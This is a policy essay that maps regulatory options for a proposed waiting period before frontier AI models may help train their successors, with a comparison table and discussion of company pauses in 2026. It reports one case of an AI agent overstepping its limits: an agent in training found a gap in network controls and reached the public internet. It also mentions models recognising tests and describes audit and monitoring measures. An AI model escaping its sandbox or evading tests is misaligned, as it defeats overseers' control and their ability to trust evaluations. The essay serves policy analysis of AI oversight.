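The main remaining disagreement is about who has to produce the evidence. When it is thin, whoever has to prove the case will usually fail. If regulators must show that an AI agent is dangerous before they can stop it, most agents will go on sale, whereas many will have to wait if developers must show that they are safe. Scientists can say what would convincingly show danger or safety, but choosing who must provide that proof means deciding who should suffer if the experts are wrong. Governments have chosen differently for different products. A new medicine stays off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective, while most new software goes on sale unless somebody shows that it does harm.

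## A worked options map for one AI decision

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed requiring developers to wait before using a much stronger AI model to help build the next one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would set the wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days at first and let a qualified agency lengthen it. During the wait, the company couldn't use the model to make future leading models more capable.

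A government could easily put this question to one of the AI panels, and the options map below shows how a panel might answer. The map is an illustration, not a finding, since no panel has reviewed it and much of the evidence is only a few weeks old.

Amodei is worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves. He says models can't yet do this without people but may be able to soon (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Reuters in The Straits Times, 2026). In November METR found that Anthropic's models were already improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If each generation speeds up work on the next, people will have less time to test each one.

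Anthropic has adopted a wait of its own, but for only 14 days. The company calls it an experiment and may lengthen it.

### Objections to the wait

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Amodei is asking for far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wants the driver to stop, and thinks Anthropic's plan amounts to slowing to 85.

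Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group proposed in July to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040, partly by spreading power across more companies and countries. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland welcomes waiting periods but wants longer ones. He would also pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China.

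Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, doesn't want to lose the benefits, and believes that people can build AI safely. He and Lifland mainly disagree about how long it will take to learn to do that. Lifland expects it to take many years, longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks an international deal is probably necessary. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

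Other people worry about the harm a delay would do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* notes that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, so a world without superintelligence isn't safe either. By one estimate, a 60-day wait would lead to a delay of 126 days, during which about 21 million people would die. But the delay would be responsible for all of those deaths only if superintelligence would have prevented them from its first day. Governments would also have to weigh the deaths a delay would cause against those a badly built system might cause.

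Another objection is that nobody has explained how a slowdown would work in practice, as Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*. One of the more detailed attempts is annawang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), a LessWrong post:

1. The developer saves a version of the model during training and sends an auditor its hash, a short fingerprint that identifies that exact version.
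2. For a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90, staff may use that version only for safety testing. They may continue to train it.
3. When the time is up, staff may use it for other work, including research on new models.

The rule would cover a family of models as soon as one version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so a company couldn't avoid the rule by making many small improvements. In an emergency, the auditor could let the company use one version early, for example to stop a model already causing damage.

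The fingerprint would show which version the testers examined, but not whether anyone had used that version for research during the wait. To check that, an auditor would also need records of what the company's staff and AI agents had been running.

OpenAI prefers a condition to a fixed number of days. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing the most advanced training runs. On the same day as Amodei's essay, the company proposed that developers agree on a series of capability limits and show that their safeguards are adequate before exceeding each one. The proposal left open where the first limit should be and how a developer would pass the check, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

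Unlike a fixed wait, a condition wouldn't hold up a harmless model for 60 days or let a dangerous one through on day 61. But somebody has to judge whether the developer has met the condition, which is harder than checking that 60 days have passed.

### How much progress happens in 60 days

METR's trend, in which the length of tasks that AI can handle doubles every 3.6 months (about 110 days), gives a rough idea of how much AI could improve during a wait. If the best agents could handle 20-hour tasks at the start and the trend continued, they would handle tasks of about 29 hours after 60 days and 35 hours after 90. Over Anthropic's 14 days, task length would grow by only about 9 per cent.

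These figures show how far AI would normally advance in that time. They don't show how much the wait would slow it down, because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both delays are longer than the waits, probably because the wait applies to each new model and the lost time adds up.

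Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He says both figures are highly uncertain and rest on generous assumptions, including that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model, so the two sets of estimates aren't independent evidence for each other.

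In September, Amodei hoped that slowing down might provide "an extra year or two". Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not achieve this, since 126 days is about a third of a year. But Amodei wants the wait to be part of a law with several other measures, and the agency could extend the wait.

The doubling figure also assumes a constant trend. If AI sped up research enough that task lengths doubled every 1.8 months, a 60-day wait would cover 1.1 doublings instead of 0.55. A fixed wait may therefore matter more as self-improvement speeds up.

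What people do with the time also matters. Anthropic has postponed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company says this helped it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that is a slight underestimate. Both could be right, because a late model can be expensive for a company even if its researchers keep working.

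### Two pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026, which gives some evidence of what companies do when no law requires them to wait.

On 7 August, a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's safety framework committed it to pausing at that point, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it planned to release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller ones continued.

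OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to research from the new security measures. Monitoring alone takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An agent in training was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network controls and reached the public internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had checked the repair and tested the system further. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

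The pauses show that a company can stop expensive work quickly and will sometimes do so without a law requiring it. But OpenAI had promised the August pause in advance, and both pauses followed specific warnings. They were also much shorter than 60 days, and OpenAI decided when to end them. The September agent got out a month after the company had announced tighter network controls, so two weeks had not been long enough to find every weakness, though a longer pause might have missed this one too.

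The pauses don't seem to have persuaded competitors to stop at the same time. In August, Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a pause coordinated with other companies, but Siddiqui notes that agreement may be difficult (*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). Anthropic has since paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

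Anthropic's 14-day wait may be the clearest evidence on voluntary waits, because the company's chief executive recommends at least 60 days. The Straits Times links the difference to competition and investor pressure. The wait may also be shorter because a company gains less safety by waiting alone than it would if its rivals had to wait too.

### Five options

| | Leave it to companies | Outside testing, no wait | Fixed wait of 60–90 days | Government power to block | General pause |
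|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **How it works** | Each developer decides when a new model may help with research; liability law still applies | Independent testers examine each much stronger model while its developer uses it | Developers may test a much stronger model but not use it to improve later ones | An agency can forbid training, internal use or release | Developers stop building stronger models while governments negotiate |
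| **Intended effect** | Precautions that suit each model | Finding dangerous behaviour that the developer missed | Time to test a model before it speeds up research | Stopping the most dangerous projects | Years to learn how to control stronger AI |
| **Rivals abroad** | No loss of lead | Little loss | May gain a few months | Gain if the agency blocks often | May overtake unless they pause too |
| **Delayed benefits** | Only what companies choose | Small | A few months | Large for blocked models | Largest, possibly years |
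| **Concentration of power** | A few companies keep the decision | Costs weigh most on small developers | May stop a leader from pulling further ahead | A government could abuse the power | May lock in today's leaders |
| **Checking compliance** | Companies' own reports | Testers' access to models and staff | Model fingerprints and records of internal use | Inspecting large training runs | Inspecting computing centres in every major AI country |
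| **Evidence** | Moderate that companies make short pauses after a warning; weak for long ones | Weak: models increasingly recognise tests | Weak: projections from one model | Indirect: medicines regulators have similar powers | Weak: OpenAI's pauses were brief, partial and by one company |
| **What would change the picture** | A company keeping to a long wait while rivals don't | Tests that reliably catch models hiding their abilities | Data on whether serious problems still turn up after the first few weeks | Official risk ratings that match later incidents | A proven way to verify a pause abroad |

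The options can be combined. Amodei wants mandatory testing, a waiting period, a government power to block, and evaluators inside each company with roughly the same access as employees. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, but thinks liability alone isn't enough. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

Anthropic could soon supply some of the missing data on waiting. If its testers find nearly every serious problem in the first 14 days, a longer wait would add little. If they are still finding new ones on the last day, 14 days is too short. The data would help other governments only if Anthropic published what its testers found and when.

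A government that cares most about staying ahead of foreign rivals has reason to prefer outside testing without a wait. One that thinks a few months of testing would reveal most dangers has reason to prefer the fixed wait. Someone who expects it to take many years to learn to control AI, and thinks losing control would be irreversible, has reason to support a general pause, but probably only if China might join.

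Giving regulators the power to block suits people who trust them more than companies. Lifland supports this power but thinks disputes over its use are unavoidable, because the science of assessing AI risks is so immature. A government that trusts developers and wants the medical benefits as early as possible might leave the decision to them. The break-even rule can't settle the choice, since experts disagree about how likely the harm is and how much of it each option would prevent.

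### The same evidence in two other reports

An evidence-only assessment might print this:

> AI is speeding up AI development. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. One group modeled a 60-day wait before each new AI model could assist research and estimated that it would delay superintelligence by about four months, though this figure is very uncertain. OpenAI paused parts of its work twice in 2026, for about two weeks or less each time. There is no direct evidence yet on whether a 60-day wait makes the next model safer.

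An assessment that recommends policies might print this:

> Governments should bar developers from using a much more capable AI model to improve later models until 60 days after its training ends. An independent agency should check compliance and have the power to extend the wait. Governments should adopt this rule now, before AI can build its successors without human help.

The evidence-only passage would help a minister answer a question in parliament or challenge a company's claim that AI plays little part in its research, but it doesn't compare a wait with testing or blocking. Writing it also involved choosing how to describe the delay. The title of Gould and Bostock's post says a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by "only 126 days". A supporter of the rule could say that the delay is more than twice as long as the wait.

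Officials could start turning the recommendation into a bill immediately, but the minister would struggle to defend the 60-day wait because the passage doesn't explain why it shouldn't be 14 days. The AI Futures Project has suggested that only models trained at least nine months earlier should be allowed to help with AI research. The choice between 14 days, 60 days and nine months is a value judgement that was made before the recommendation reached the minister.

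Most governments also have no leading AI developer to regulate. Their ministers could support the recommended rule at the UN, but they couldn't apply it to anybody. The map would help them more, because it shows that a general pause depends on inspections in several countries, which they could help to negotiate. It also shows what data they could ask Anthropic and OpenAI to publish.

But the map takes much longer to read than either passage, and a minister who had already decided against waiting could quote "May gain a few months" and leave out the rest.

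### Choices behind the map

Someone else could have drawn a different map from the same evidence. This one starts with a question that the head of an AI company asked, so every option is about whether to slow developers down. A trade union or a health ministry might have started by asking who should own the strongest models or what those models should work on first.

Like the climate scenarios, the map leaves out some serious proposals. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* suggests allowing companies to use only publicly released models for their own research, so that outsiders can see which models are helping to build the next generation. Lifland favours limits on the computing power that companies spend on AI research. The map could also have included a column for OpenAI's capability limits.

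The general pause has only one column, although an American pause that China ignored would have very different effects from one that both countries agreed to. Splitting the column would probably make the agreed pause look better and the American one worse. The words "weak" and "moderate" are also judgements, and someone who thinks OpenAI's pauses reveal little about other companies could fairly change "moderate" to "weak".

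The row on rivals abroad is written from the viewpoint of the United States. It lists a smaller lead for the leading developers as a drawback, but a government in Nairobi or Paris might not mind if American companies lost a few months, and might even see that as a benefit.
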